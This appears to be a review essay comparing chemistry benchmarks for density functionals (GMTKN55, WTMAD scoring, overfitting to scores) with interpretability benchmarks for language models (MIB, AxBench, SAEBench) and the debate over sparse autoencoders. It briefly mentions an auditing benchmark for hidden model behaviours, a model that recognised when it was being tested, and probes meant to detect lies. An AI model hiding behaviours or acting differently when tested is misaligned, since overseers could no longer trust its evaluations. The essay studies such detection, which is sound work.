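Goerigk, Hansen and colleagues (2017) arrived at the 217 variants in *A look at the density functional theory zoo with the advanced GMTKN55* by testing many functionals both with and without a dispersion correction. A full test of one functional takes 2,462 calculations on GMTKN55 and about 14,000 on GSCDB137.

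### Atomization energies and reaction energies

*A thorough benchmark of density functional methods for general main group thermochemistry* (Goerigk and Grimme, 2011) used GMTKN30 to check whether a functional that is good at atomization energies is also good at reaction energies. The correlation between a functional's average error on 99 atomization energies and its weighted error on reactions was only 0.4. Differences in atomization error therefore account for about 16% of the variation in reaction error.

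The error in a reaction energy depends on how the errors in the atomization energies combine. Suppose a functional makes the atomization energies of a reactant and a product both 3 kcal/mol too high. The errors cancel, and the reaction energy is right. If one is 3 too high and the other 3 too low, the reaction energy is off by 6, although the average size of the atomization errors is the same. Chemists often assume that errors will mostly cancel. Goerigk and colleagues cite a 2017 study in which Rodney Bartlett's group derived 11,247 reaction energies from 140 atomization energies and found that the errors sometimes grew instead.

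B3LYP, by far the most popular functional at the time, was the worst of 23 hybrids on reaction energies in the 2011 test. Its three parameters came from a fit to the G1 set, but that fit doesn't fully explain the result, because its precursor B3PW91 has the same parameters and was among the best. Chemists who had compared the two only on atomization energies would have had little warning of the difference.

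### Cleaning up 8,377 energies

GSCDB137 began as a merger of GMTKN55 with MGCDB84, a database that Head-Gordon's group published in 2017. Many test sets appeared in both, and Liang and Head-Gordon kept the version of each with the more accurate reference values. Where one set contained another, they kept the smaller one if they thought it was representative. They removed reactions that had the same molecule on both sides, because every functional gives an energy of zero for these.

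They then replaced older reference values with better ones and deleted seven sets whose values were not accurate enough. They found that many of the published spin states in a set of transition-metal atoms were wrong. When they removed entries from a set, they usually added the new number of entries to its name. For example, C60ISO, the set of 60-atom carbon cages, became C60ISO7, which should prevent confusion between results on its seven remaining energies and results on the original nine.

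Some entries had a problem called spin contamination. Programs often let spin-up and spin-down electrons occupy different orbitals, which can produce a mixture of states with different total spins. Chemists detect this from $\langle S^2\rangle$, which should equal $S(S+1)$ for a molecule with total spin $S$. That is 0 if all the electrons are paired and 0.75 if one is unpaired, so a value of 0.5 for a molecule with paired electrons is a sign of contamination. The mixing may be an artefact of the method, or it may mean that more than one arrangement of the electrons is needed to describe the molecule, as with ozone.

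Liang and Head-Gordon used a wavefunction method to distinguish these cases. When the mixing was real, they kept the molecule if its reference value came from an experiment, a suitable CCSD(T) calculation or something better. Otherwise, they dropped its reactions. This rule excludes doubtful reference values but keeps some difficult molecules. For example, one set of 202 energies consists entirely of multireference cases.

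The new electric-field properties include dipole moments and polarizabilities, which measure how easily a field shifts a molecule's electrons. Liang and Head-Gordon calculate all of them from differences in energy, so that developers can also use them for training. A dipole moment, for instance, is the rate at which the energy changes in a weak electric field $F$:

$$\mu\approx-\frac{E(F)-E(-F)}{2F}$$

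Head-Gordon's group used its own functionals for some of the screening, which is a weakness of the curation. For example, after ωB97M-V gave large errors for three molecules in very strong fields, Liang and Head-Gordon moved those entries to a separate set that does not count towards the results. They explained that the errors disappeared with a different basis set. Three entries out of more than 8,000 hardly matter, but a group that ranks its own functionals would do better to screen the data with someone else's.

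### What the databases show about the ladder

Higher rungs do better on average. For the barrier heights in GMTKN55, the average weighted score was 16.8 on the second rung, 11.6 on the third, 7.8 on the fourth and 3.5 on the fifth, where lower is better. Liang and Head-Gordon found the same order with a different score. For each test set, they averaged the second-, third- and fourth-lowest errors among the hybrids and called this the standard error. They left out the lowest in case that functional was overfitted to the set. They then divided every functional's error by the standard error, so a score of 1 means about as good as the leading hybrids:

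| Rung | Functional | All sets | Barriers | Electric-field properties | Frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | SPW92 | 12.25 | 9.98 | 4.36 | 4.27 |
| 2 | revPBE | 3.18 | 5.98 | 3.95 | 3.68 |
| 3 | r²SCAN | 2.61 | 4.73 | 2.18 | 1.03 |
| 3 | B97M-V | 1.75 | 2.59 | 2.71 | 1.42 |
| 4 | PBE0 | 2.27 | 2.98 | 1.57 | 0.72 |
| 4 | ωB97X-V | 1.31 | 1.57 | 1.04 | 1.19 |
| 4 | CF22D | 1.25 | 1.12 | 1.98 | 2.86 |
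| 4 | ωB97M-V | 1.08 | 1.06 | 1.81 | 0.92 |
| 5 | revDSD-PBEP86 | 1.52 | 1.22 | 1.89 | 0.33 |
| 5 | ωB97M(2) | 0.79 | 0.67 | 1.04 | 0.88 |

Liang and Head-Gordon conclude that double hybrids lower mean errors by about 25% compared with the best hybrids. This is true of ωB97M(2), whose score is 27% below that of ωB97M-V, but the only other double hybrid they tested, revDSD-PBEP86, did worse overall than three hybrids. Double hybrids are also easier to misuse. The developers of ωB97M(2) left the inner electrons out of its perturbation-theory term, and users have to do the same. When Liang and Head-Gordon included those electrons, the average error of ωB97M(2) on alkane atomization energies rose from 0.18 to 6.24 kcal/mol.

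The ranking changes for the new kinds of property. ωB97M-V has the best overall score of the 14 hybrids but the third-worst score on electric-field properties. CF22D, a machine-learned functional with more than 50 parameters, is the second-best hybrid overall but the worst on frequencies. Liang and Head-Gordon suspect that both may be overfitted to energies, which is close to what Medvedev and colleagues had argued about electron densities. But M06-2X, which is also heavily fitted, was the best hybrid on electric-field properties, so fitting to energies evidently doesn't always make other properties less accurate.

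The evidence on frequencies is more limited because it comes from a single set of 275 vibrations in pairs of molecules. PBE0 was the best hybrid on this set, but in earlier work by Head-Gordon's group, B3LYP did better on vibrations of ordinary chemical bonds.

Three of the leading functionals, B97M-V, ωB97X-V and ωB97M-V, come from Head-Gordon's own group, which had used much of the older data to choose them. Their lead on energies is therefore partly due to being tested on data used to select them. But Goerigk and colleagues had already found ωB97X-V to be the best hybrid on GMTKN55, so the lead is not only a product of the group's own database.

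### How WTMAD-2 weights 55 test sets

A plain average of the errors over GMTKN55 would be misleading because its energies differ so much in size. The attractions between noble-gas atoms in one set average 0.58 kcal/mol, while the energies needed to remove two electrons from a molecule average 654 kcal/mol. An error of 1 kcal/mol is therefore larger than the average energy in the first set but only about 0.15% of the average in the second.

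Goerigk and colleagues first tried averaging percentage errors. One pair of peptide shapes differs in energy by only 0.02 kcal/mol, and a very good double-hybrid functional predicted 0.16. This error of about 700% raised the functional's average for the 18 energies in the set to 56.8%, from about 19% without the pair. Miller and colleagues ran into the same problem when they scored a circuit prompt by prompt.

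Goerigk and colleagues therefore divided each set's average error by the set's average energy, which a single tiny value can't distort as much. Their score, WTMAD-2, stands for the second version of a weighted total mean absolute deviation:

$$\mathrm{WTMAD\text{-}2}=\sum_{i=1}^{55}\frac{N_i}{1505}\cdot\frac{56.84}{\overline{|\Delta E|}_i}\cdot\mathrm{MAD}_i$$

Here $N_i$ is the number of energies in set $i$, $\overline{|\Delta E|}_i$ is their average size, and $\mathrm{MAD}_i$ is the functional's average error on them. The constant 56.84 is the average of $\overline{|\Delta E|}_i$ over all 55 sets, in kcal/mol.

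WTMAD-2 is a score for ranking functionals. Goerigk and colleagues warn that it is not an average error, although it has the same unit. Skala's figure of 2.8 kcal/mol on GMTKN55 is a WTMAD-2, so a chemist should not expect errors of about 2.8 kcal/mol on a typical molecule.

Bryenton and Johnson (2025), in *WTMAD-4*, found that the formula makes some sets count for almost nothing. They calculated typical errors by averaging over 19 functionals. BH76, a set of 76 reaction barriers, has an average energy of 18.61 kcal/mol and a typical error of 4.81, so it contributes

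$$\frac{76}{1505}\times\frac{56.84}{18.61}\times4.81\approx0.742$$

IL16 contains 16 pairs of oppositely charged ions, with an average energy of 109.04 and a typical error of 0.59. It contributes

$$\frac{16}{1505}\times\frac{56.84}{109.04}\times0.59\approx0.0033$$

The first contribution is more than 200 times the second, partly because of the number of energies and partly because of the larger error on barriers. The rest of the difference comes from assuming that large energies are hard to calculate accurately. The energies in IL16 are large because opposite charges attract strongly, but functionals describe that attraction well.

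These weights also affect which errors developers have reason to reduce. Lowering the average error by 1 kcal/mol on BH76, which covers reaction barriers, improves WTMAD-2 by 0.154, about 28 times the 0.0055 improvement from the same change on IL16.

Before settling on a score, Goerigk and colleagues compared 11 ways of combining the errors, and all of them gave a similar overall picture, including the order of the rungs. This agreement supports their broad conclusions, but it is much weaker evidence about the order of functionals with close scores.

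### A functional fitted to the score

In their 2017 paper, Goerigk and colleagues challenged developers to beat the best scores. Some optimised for the score directly. For example, the developers of XYG8, a double hybrid, chose its eight parameters to minimise WTMAD-2. XYG8 ranked third among the double hybrids that Bryenton and Johnson compared.

Bryenton and Johnson then proposed new weights based on the typical size of the errors:

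$$\mathrm{WTMAD\text{-}4}=\frac{1}{55}\sum_{i=1}^{55}w_i\,\mathrm{MAD}_i$$

The weights $w_i$ range from 0.5 for sets where functionals usually make large errors to 50 for sets where they make very small ones. BH76 has a weight of 2.5 and IL16 a weight of 10, so BH76 now contributes about twice as much as IL16. For the 19 functionals, every set contributes about 1% to 3% of the total.

With these weights, XYG8 fell from 3rd to 16th. It did worse than other double hybrids on five sets that WTMAD-2 weights lightly, including the carbon cages and the clusters of water molecules. Bryenton and Johnson describe this as overfitting to BH76. They cite Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once people make it their target. They think the danger is greatest when developers use AI to design functionals.

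XYG8 fell 13 places, but its WTMAD-4 of 2.54 is close to those of the functionals in 5th to 10th place, which score between 2.50 and 2.52. Bryenton and Johnson estimate that scores calculated from other groups' published data are uncertain by 1 to 2%, or up to 0.05 here, so the order within this group means very little. The more important change is that XYG8 lost its lead. By WTMAD-2, it had been 11% better than the functional in sixth place.

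Other rankings changed too. PW6B95 rose from 10th to 2nd among the hybrids, and one version of LC-ωPBE dropped from 7th to outside the top ten. ωB97X-V stayed first. The best third-rung functional slightly outperformed the best second-rung one by WTMAD-2, but the two were nearly equal by WTMAD-4 (7.73 and 7.74). Bryenton and Johnson conclude that the third rung offers no advantage on GMTKN55. However, they did not test B97M-V, which does much better than the third-rung functionals in their comparison.

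The new weights also depend on judgment. Bryenton and Johnson adjusted eight of them by hand, for reasons such as how well a set represents its category. Twelve of the 19 functionals behind the weights use a dispersion correction that Johnson helped develop. There is no sign that this favored her correction, which three of the top ten hybrids use under either score. Still, any choice of weights reflects how much a chemist cares about barriers compared with, say, pairs of ions.

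### Randomly generated molecules

Reweighting cannot correct a bias in the choice of molecules. Chemists tend to test what they already study, and developers fit functionals to the same kinds of molecules. In 2009 Martin Korth and Grimme proposed "mindless benchmarking", in which a computer generates molecules at random so that no chemist's habits affect the choice. Their first set contained 165 molecules of eight atoms each. GMTKN55 replaced it with MB16-43, which has 43 molecules of 16 atoms.

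One molecule in the new set contains six hydrogen atoms, two each of boron, nitrogen and oxygen, and one each of fluorine, sodium, aluminium and chlorine. Nobody would have thought of making it. The test is to calculate the energy of converting it into simple molecules:

$$2\,\mathrm{H_6B_2N_2O_2FNaAlCl}+4\,\mathrm{H_2}\rightarrow4\,\mathrm{BH_3}+2\,\mathrm{N_2}+2\,\mathrm{O_2}+\mathrm{F_2}+2\,\mathrm{NaH}+2\,\mathrm{AlH_3}+\mathrm{Cl_2}$$

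Such a reaction breaks nearly every bond and replaces it with a different kind, so errors have little chance to cancel. Most hybrids had average errors above 15 kcal/mol. The best functional, a double hybrid, had an average error of 6.5 kcal/mol, and the worst had one of 76.5. PW6B95 was the best hybrid at 9.0 and had also been the best conventional hybrid on the earlier set of random molecules. Doing well on two independently generated sets is good evidence that a functional remains accurate when the bonding is unfamiliar.

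ωB97X-V, the best hybrid overall, had an average error of more than 32 kcal/mol. WTMAD-2 hardly registers this. Because the energies in MB16-43 are so large, an error of 32 adds only about 0.11 to the functional's total of 3.93.

A functional that does badly on random molecules can still be suitable for ordinary organic chemistry. An error of 32 kcal/mol is about 7% of the average energy in the set, and most chemists will never meet a molecule like these. The result matters more to a chemist who plans to use the functional on new kinds of compounds. Another advantage of random sets is that chemists can generate a new one after developers have started fitting to the old one, though they must then calculate accurate reference values for it, which is most of the work.

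### Rules for publishing and using a benchmark

Bryenton and Johnson could rescore 115 functionals without repeating any calculations because earlier groups had published the average error for each of the 55 sets. If those groups had reported only WTMAD-2, nobody could have checked which errors the weighting obscured. Publishing the error for every individual energy would be better still. Bryenton and Johnson's scores are uncertain by 1 to 2%, partly because they lacked complete results for the older functionals and often could not tell which reference values the earlier groups had used.

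Chemists should also state which version of a database they used. When Goerigk and colleagues recalculated the reference energies for six pairs of aluminium compounds, the values changed by an average of 1.4 kcal/mol. The functional MN12-SX, which had been the best of 83 against the old values, came 18th against the new ones. Two double hybrids moved into first and second place.

The 2017 GMTKN55 paper gave the average energy for MB16-43 as 414.73 kcal/mol instead of 468.39, according to the University of Bonn's *GMTKN55* page. The correction raises the average over all 55 sets from 56.84 to 57.82, so every WTMAD-2 in the paper is slightly wrong, although its general conclusions still hold. Some later papers used the corrected value and others the old one. Switching between them changes a score by 1.7%, while the double hybrids ranked sixth to tenth by WTMAD-2 are within 1.5% of each other.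 A chemist who compares scores from two papers that used different values could therefore rank these methods in the wrong order.

Developers should keep some data out of the fitting so that they can test the functional on it. DH24, another double hybrid, ranks first by both WTMAD-2 and WTMAD-4, which Bryenton and Johnson take as a sign that it may be more robust than XYG8. But its developers fitted it to GMTKN55, so neither score tests it on unfamiliar problems. Test data can also enter a functional indirectly. Grimme's group fitted its D3 dispersion correction partly to sets that are also in GMTKN55, and a functional that uses D3 benefits from that fit. Liang and Head-Gordon offer GSCDB137 for both training and testing, but developers who train on all of it will need another database to test their functional.

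The worst results deserve as much attention as the average. In Liang and Head-Gordon's comparison, the functional revDSD-PBEP86 had a poor score of 3.07 on the 11 sets of isomerization energies, the energy differences between molecules made of the same atoms. Without the carbon cages, where its average error was about 36 kcal/mol, it would have scored 1.53. Chemists should avoid this functional for such cages but can ignore the failure if they work with small organic molecules.

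Looking at failures can also show how to predict them. The double hybrid revDSD-PBEP86 was wrong by about 20 kcal/mol for a group of three benzoquinone molecules, where PBE0 was off by less than 0.1. Liang and Head-Gordon traced the error to spin contamination, then sorted all 8,377 entries by whether the calculations showed it. The double hybrid was more accurate than PBE0 in 78% of cases where neither calculation was contaminated, but in only 38% of cases where its calculation alone was contaminated. Checking for contamination doesn't require a reference value, so a chemist can do it for a new molecule before deciding which of the two functionals to trust.

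## Comparing interpretability tools on shared tests

Chemists can compare functionals on GMTKN55 because every group calculates the same energies. Before 2025, interpretability researchers usually chose their own tasks and scores when testing a new method, so it was hard to tell whether the method improved on older ones. Three benchmarks from early 2025 made broader comparisons possible. MIB tests methods for finding circuits and variables, AxBench tests methods for detecting and steering concepts, and SAEBench compares sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with one another.

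### Circuits and variables in MIB

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) used four main tasks: indirect object identification, arithmetic on numbers of up to two digits, multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, and school science questions. The models were GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. Each prompt comes with a fixed second prompt that supplies the replacement activations, which removes one of the choices that made earlier faithfulness scores hard to compare.

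To test a circuit-finding method, they rank a model's connections by the method's scores, build circuits from the top 0.1%, 0.2% and so on up to 50%, and measure the faithfulness $f$ of each. Their main score is the average distance from perfect faithfulness,

$$\mathrm{CMD}=\int_0^1 |1-f(k)|\,dk$$

where $k$ is the share of connections in the circuit and 0 is the best result. Because of the absolute value, a circuit that overshoots can't cancel one that undershoots. The table gives the distances for indirect object identification, together with the computation each method needs for a pair of prompts:

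| Method | Passes through the model | GPT-2 | Qwen-2.5 | Gemma-2 | Llama-3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | None | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| Exact patching | 1 forward pass per connection | 0.02 | 0.49 | not run | not run |
| EAP | 2 forward, 1 backward | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| EAP-IG | About 5 times as much as EAP | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.01 |

EAP-IG did best on average across the tasks. Exact patching did badly on Qwen-2.5, even though it measures the effect of each connection without approximation. Mueller and colleagues suggest this may be because exact patching is so slow that they had to run it on fewer examples. It also replaces one connection at a time, and the effects it measures may not predict what happens when many connections change together. If the number of examples is the reason, a researcher with limited computing time could do better with an approximate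 method on many examples than with an exact one on a few.

The score has a weakness similar to that of WTMAD-2 in chemistry. It gives every percentage point of connections the same weight, so circuits with more than half of the network's connections determine half of the score. Suppose a method's circuits failed completely with up to 1% of connections and worked perfectly with 2% or more. Its distance would be only about 0.015, which looks nearly perfect. But researchers usually want circuits of around 1%, because larger ones are too big to understand. Two methods with distances of 0.01 and 0.03 may therefore differ a lot on these small circuits, and a reader has to look at the faithfulness for each size.

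The other half of MIB tests whether a method can find a particular variable in a model's activations. For example, a model might add 17 and 25 by working out that the units add up to more than 9 and carrying a one. To test a claim about where the model stores this carry, Mueller and colleagues record the activations there while the model calculates 30 + 47, which has no carry, and insert them while it calculates 17 + 25. If the claim is right, the model should answer 32. A method's score is the percentage of such swaps that give the predicted answer.

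The best method was distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns from examples which directions in activation space to swap. For the position of the right answer in the colour questions, DAS averaged 77% across Llama-3.1's layers, compared with 66% for choosing among the raw numbers in the activation, 58% for choosing among SAE features, and 46% for swapping the whole activation. DAS had an advantage because it builds its directions for the variable being tested, whereas the SAE's features were already fixed. The raw numbers had no such advantage, but they still did at least as well as SAE features on nearly every variable.

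No method found the carry reliably. DAS averaged 54% in Llama-3.1, and in Gemma-2 the results were no better than chance. Mueller and colleagues point out that the models may not have a carry variable at all, so a bad score in MIB may not be the method's fault. A chemist who gets a bad score for a functional knows that the functional is at fault, because the molecule certainly has an energy.

Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) invited other groups to compete on MIB and reported the results in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*. Few groups entered, but their entries improved on the original results. One team averaged the scores of several circuit-finding methods, and another dropped connections whose effect changed sign from one sample of prompts to the next. Neither approach scored best on every measure. To locate variables, a team added a non-linear step to DAS, which raised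 the average score for a city's country in Llama-3.1 from 58% to 70%.

Arad and colleagues warn that a flexible non-linear method may learn the variable itself instead of finding it in the model, which resembles overfitting a functional. The simpler of the two non-linear versions scored 53% on the carry, no better than ordinary DAS. This is mildly reassuring, because it means the method did not produce a variable wherever the researchers looked for one. The organisers also acknowledge that they did not compare computing times, and that these could differ greatly between methods with similar scores.

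### Detection and steering in AxBench

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, tested methods on 500 concepts at each of two layers in Gemma-2 2B and 9B. A method has to detect whether a text contains a concept, and steer the model into writing about it. For detection, the score is the probability that a text with the concept ranks above one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. For steering, a language model grades each response from 0 to 2 on whether it includes the concept, follows the user's instruction and is fluent. The harmonic mean combines the three grades:

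$$\text{score}=\frac{3}{1/c+1/i+1/f}$$

Grades of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a single zero makes the whole score zero. This prevents a method from winning by making the model repeat "Golden Gate Bridge" whatever the user asks. Average results were:

| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, Wu and colleagues' own method | 0.938 | 0.543 |
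| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not tested |

Asking the model to include a concept worked much better than any method that changed its activations. For detecting concepts, three methods that learn a direction from labelled examples were about equally good. A classifier that only counted words, without looking inside the model, scored 0.914. Without that baseline, a reader might take the SAE score of 0.917 as impressive evidence that SAE features capture concepts.

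Linear probes were among the best methods for detection and among the worst for steering. A single ranking of interpretability tools would hide this, just as a single ranking of functionals hides the difference between their accuracy on energies and their accuracy on electric-field properties.

Wu and colleagues say that the supervised methods are much cheaper to train than SAEs, but their results tables don't list costs. They do report that each training example cost less than $0.00006 to generate and that each concept needed 144 examples. The examples for one concept therefore cost less than a cent, and those for 16,000 concepts would cost less than $140. However, someone has to specify those concepts in advance, whereas training an SAE produces a list of concepts without that step.

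### How opinion on sparse autoencoders changed

SAEs became popular in 2023, when researchers at Anthropic and a separate group led by Hoagy Cunningham found that SAE features in small language models were easier to interpret than single neurons. In 2024 Anthropic extracted millions of features from Claude 3 Sonnet. For a day, it let the public talk to a version of the model with the Golden Gate Bridge feature turned up. OpenAI's SAE for GPT-4 and Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope followed the same year.

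AxBench was one of several disappointing results for SAEs in 2025. Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues compared probes on SAE features with ordinary logistic regression on activations. They included cases with few labelled examples, wrong labels, or test texts unlike the training texts, where a short list of meaningful features might have helped. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) reports that the SAE probes did worse in all three conditions. Google DeepMind's interpretability team got a similar result in tests on harmful requests and announced that it would give SAE research a lower priority.

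Defenders of SAEs replied that they were being tested on the wrong tasks. Kenny Peng and colleagues argued in 2025 that SAEs are useful for discovering concepts nobody has thought of, but not for acting on concepts that researchers can already name. If a researcher has labelled examples of a concept, a probe can learn it directly, and an SAE trained without labels is unlikely to do better. Wu and colleagues also acknowledge that their supervised methods require researchers to know the concepts in advance.

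The argument is sound, but the evidence for it is mixed. In AuditBench, SAEs did little to help the agent discover hidden behaviours, though the agent didn't always follow up on the leads it got from them. The features an SAE finds also depend on chance. Chanin cites work by Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose in which two SAEs trained on the same data with different random starting points shared only about 30% of their features. He also cites a 2026 comparison by Anton Korznikov and colleagues in which SAEs with random features did as well as trained ones on several common tests.

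Another reply is that the features are better than their labels. AxBench supports this for detection. When Wu and colleagues used labelled examples to choose the feature for each concept, the SAE's score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, but steering did not improve. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replaced the automatic labels with topic tags. They ran posts from online forums, such as those for cooking and law, through Gemma-2 9B and matched each SAE feature to the tag it tracked best. On several forums, steering with these features came close to the score Wu and colleagues reported for LoRA.

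This is a real improvement, but the comparison with LoRA is unfair. Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the 50 best matches between features and tags and compared the results with a LoRA score for a different set of concepts. Prompting still beat the SAEs, and it also did better on the new tags than on the old labels, perhaps because "baseball" is easier to follow than a long automatic description. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering with features as controlled damage to the model, which makes it less useful in products. They argue that it is still a good way for researchers to check that a feature's label is right.

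By 2026, people still working on SAEs were claiming less for them. Jørgensen and Hansen write that the early optimism has faded and that SAEs are no panacea. Chanin still treats them as a core tool but doubts that the field can tell which ones are good. Google DeepMind also continued to work on them, publishing a second version of Gemma Scope in 2025. The October 2026 survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* considers separately whether SAEs recover a model's features, whether people can interpret those features and whether they are useful, which is better than asking whether SAEs work.

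### Whether reconstruction error predicts usefulness

Developers of SAEs have mostly tried to reduce reconstruction error while using as few features as possible. In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) tested whether this improves SAEs in other ways. They trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs on Gemma-2 2B and Pythia-160M, and scored them on eight measures. Besides reconstruction, the tests cover how well automatic labels predict a feature's activity, whether single features match known concepts, and whether a researcher can change one fact in the model without changing others, such as making it say that Paris is in Japan but still say that people there speak French.

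The Matryoshka design did best on five of the eight tests at the usual levels of sparsity, although it reconstructed activations slightly worse than the leading designs. Its features form nested groups, so it learns both general and specific concepts. When Karvonen and colleagues increased the number of features from about 4,000 to 65,000, reconstruction and automatic labels improved, but most designs got worse at keeping separate concepts in separate features.

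One reason is a problem called feature absorption. Suppose an SAE has a feature for "pig" and another for "mammal", and a text about pigs activates both. If the second feature changes to "mammal, except pigs", the SAE can reconstruct the text just as well with one fewer active feature. Training rewards this change, but anyone who then uses the feature to find texts about mammals will miss the ones about pigs. Karvonen and colleagues describe features for words starting with S that fail on an arbitrary 5% of such words.

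Reconstruction error is of some use as a guide. The oldest design, ReLU, was the worst at reconstruction and also did worse than all the others on four of the remaining tests. The measure seems able to identify a poor design but not to choose among good ones. Similarly, chemists found that a functional's accuracy on atomization energies is only weakly related to its accuracy on reactions.

David Chanin, who had helped to build SAEBench, later found that some of this evidence was unreliable. In his 2026 audit he scored one SAE five times, changing only the random seed. On a test called targeted probe perturbation, which removes the features for one concept and checks whether others survive, the average score was 0.094 with a standard deviation of 0.021 when he removed 50 features. For two single runs to differ reliably, the gap has to exceed

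$$2.78\times\sqrt{2}\times0.021\approx0.083$$

which is nearly as large as the score itself. A newer probing test, which uses 113 datasets instead of five, needs a gap of only 0.004 to 0.008. Chemists seldom have to worry about this kind of noise, because a DFT program with the same settings should give almost the same energy every time.

Chanin also tracked SAEs' scores during training. With 500 features removed, scores on targeted probe perturbation and a related test, spurious correlation removal, fell as training continued. If the tests measured quality correctly, an untrained SAE would be better than a trained one. He then built artificial activations from 16,384 known features so he could measure exactly how good an SAE was. On spurious correlation removal, 11 of 35 trained SAEs scored higher than a perfect one. He recommends that researchers stop using both tests.

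These were two of the five tests on which Matryoshka had won. It still leads on absorption, on changing one fact at a time and on the original probing test, so there is still evidence, though less of it, that reconstruction error is a poor guide. Chanin's results also show why developers keep using reconstruction error. He trained four similar Matryoshka SAEs, each from three random starting points, and the four differed reliably on only seven of 34 measures. Four of those seven were measures of reconstruction. On several of the other 27, each starting point gave a different winner. Developers can measure reconstruction precisely, but it isn't what they want to know, and most of the measures that come closer are too noisy to guide small improvements.

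New tests continue to appear, including *CE-Bench* (2025) and *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026). Before anyone uses a new test to rank SAEs, it needs the kind of check that Chanin ran. At a minimum, its developers should repeat it with different seeds and confirm that trained SAEs beat untrained ones.

### Practical tasks or full understanding

Neel Nanda leads the Google DeepMind interpretability team that gave SAEs a lower priority. By July 2025, when Rob Wiblin interviewed him for a podcast, he no longer expected researchers to reverse-engineer models completely. Late that year his team set out its new approach in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which recommends judging research by proxy tasks that researchers can score today and that stand in for safety problems they expect later. It also recommends starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting, probes or reading the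 model's written reasoning, and designing something more complex only if those fail.

The main reason to test interpretability tools on tasks is that researchers can easily fool themselves about whether an explanation is good, while a task gives an objective result. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) gives the example of Anthropic's work on a Claude Sonnet model that could recognise when it was being tested, where simple activation steering worked better than complex methods. Google DeepMind still allows curiosity-driven projects, but wants researchers to set a time limit and finish with a task that checks whether they have learned anything.

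Critics think this would exclude the most valuable research. A reply posted under *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argues that nobody could have predicted the uses of Newton's mechanics or Darwin's theory before the theories existed, least of all within ten years. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that methods that look inside a model have to compete with prompting, even though they need extra work and prompting doesn't. Research then survives by beating that baseline, whether or not it has helped anyone understand the model.

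The history of DFT partly supports both sides. Becke's test scores convinced chemists before anyone could explain the results, but chemists could not have predicted the problem with polyethylene from those scores. A safety researcher is in a similar position with a probe that detects lies in every available example. The score is good evidence that the probe will work on similar cases, but the researcher needs some understanding of what the probe responds to to anticipate where it will fail.

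Google DeepMind's rule is right for claims that a tool is useful. Trying a prompt or a probe first takes little effort, and AxBench shows how misleading a result can be without that comparison. The rule is less suitable for claims to understand a mechanism, which can be true even if the understanding doesn't yet help with any task. Researchers can measure such understanding without requiring it to beat a prompt, either by using it to predict the results of new interventions or by checking whether it shortens a proof, as Gross and colleagues did.

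### What the benchmarks record and leave out

Mature chemical databases have several features that help users interpret a score. The interpretability benchmarks have some of them:

| Feature | MIB | SAEBench | AxBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable test data | Fixed pairs of prompts, but the benchmark is meant to grow | Tests added since publication | Published concept lists and examples |
| Results by subset | By task and model | By test, with no overall score | By model and layer |
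| Held-back items | Private test set with names that are not in the public one | Known concepts come from public datasets | Separate test examples, but published |
| Cost | How the number of passes grows | Time to run the tests | Price of training examples |
| Largest model | 8 billion parameters | 9 billion | 9 billion |

Unlike GMTKN55, MIB has a private test set, so developers can't fit a method to the answers. Karvonen and colleagues avoided the problem with WTMAD-2 by not combining their tests into one number, because they considered any weights arbitrary.

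Version numbers matter more as the benchmarks change. SAEBench now has two probing tests, and Chanin found one much more reliable than the other, so "SAEBench probing score" is ambiguous. Some tests also rely on a commercial language model as a judge, as SAEBench does with GPT-4o mini for automatic labels. If OpenAI changes or withdraws the model, later scores may not be comparable with earlier ones. Judges also make mistakes. Jørgensen and Hansen found responses that clearly matched the intended topic but were graded 0 for it.

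None of the three benchmarks gives a reader enough information to compare the total computing two methods need. SAEBench comes closest. Its tests take 110 minutes per SAE on an ordinary graphics card, after about two and a half hours of preparation shared by all the SAEs. But those times cover only testing, and a user also needs to know how much computing it takes to train and run an SAE.

The lack of large models is the most serious gap for safety. All the language models in these benchmarks date from 2024 or earlier, and the largest has 9 billion parameters. Results can change with model size even within this range. Matryoshka's advantage on spurious correlation removal appeared in Gemma-2 2B but not in Pythia-160M, although that test is doubtful. Outside researchers can't patch the activations of a closed model such as Claude, so only its developer could add it to a benchmark. The developer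 could run the private tests and publish the scores without releasing the model.

A better database would record enough about each result for readers to decide whether it applies to their own problem. The table shows a sample entry, using MIB's results for indirect object identification in Qwen-2.5 where they exist. The suggested fields are based on what has gone wrong in interpretability and computational chemistry.

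| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Question | Which connections make the model choose the right name? |
| Version | Exact model weights, prompt set and scoring code, each with a version number |
| Test items | 1,000 private prompts with names that are not in the public set |
| Replacement and score | Activations from the paired prompt; difference in score between the two names |
| Method and settings | EAP-IG, five blends, number of training prompts |
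| Result | Distance of 0.02, plus faithfulness at each circuit size and on the worst prompts |
| Simple baselines | Random ranking 0.72; EAP 0.15 |
| Exact check | Patching on a random sample of connections, singly and in groups |
| Spread | Results from at least five samples of training prompts |
| Cost | Forward and backward passes, GPU time, memory, labelled examples and hours of human work |
| Earlier use | Whether the developers used these prompts to design or tune the method |
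| Known failures | Prompts or types of circuit on which the method does badly |

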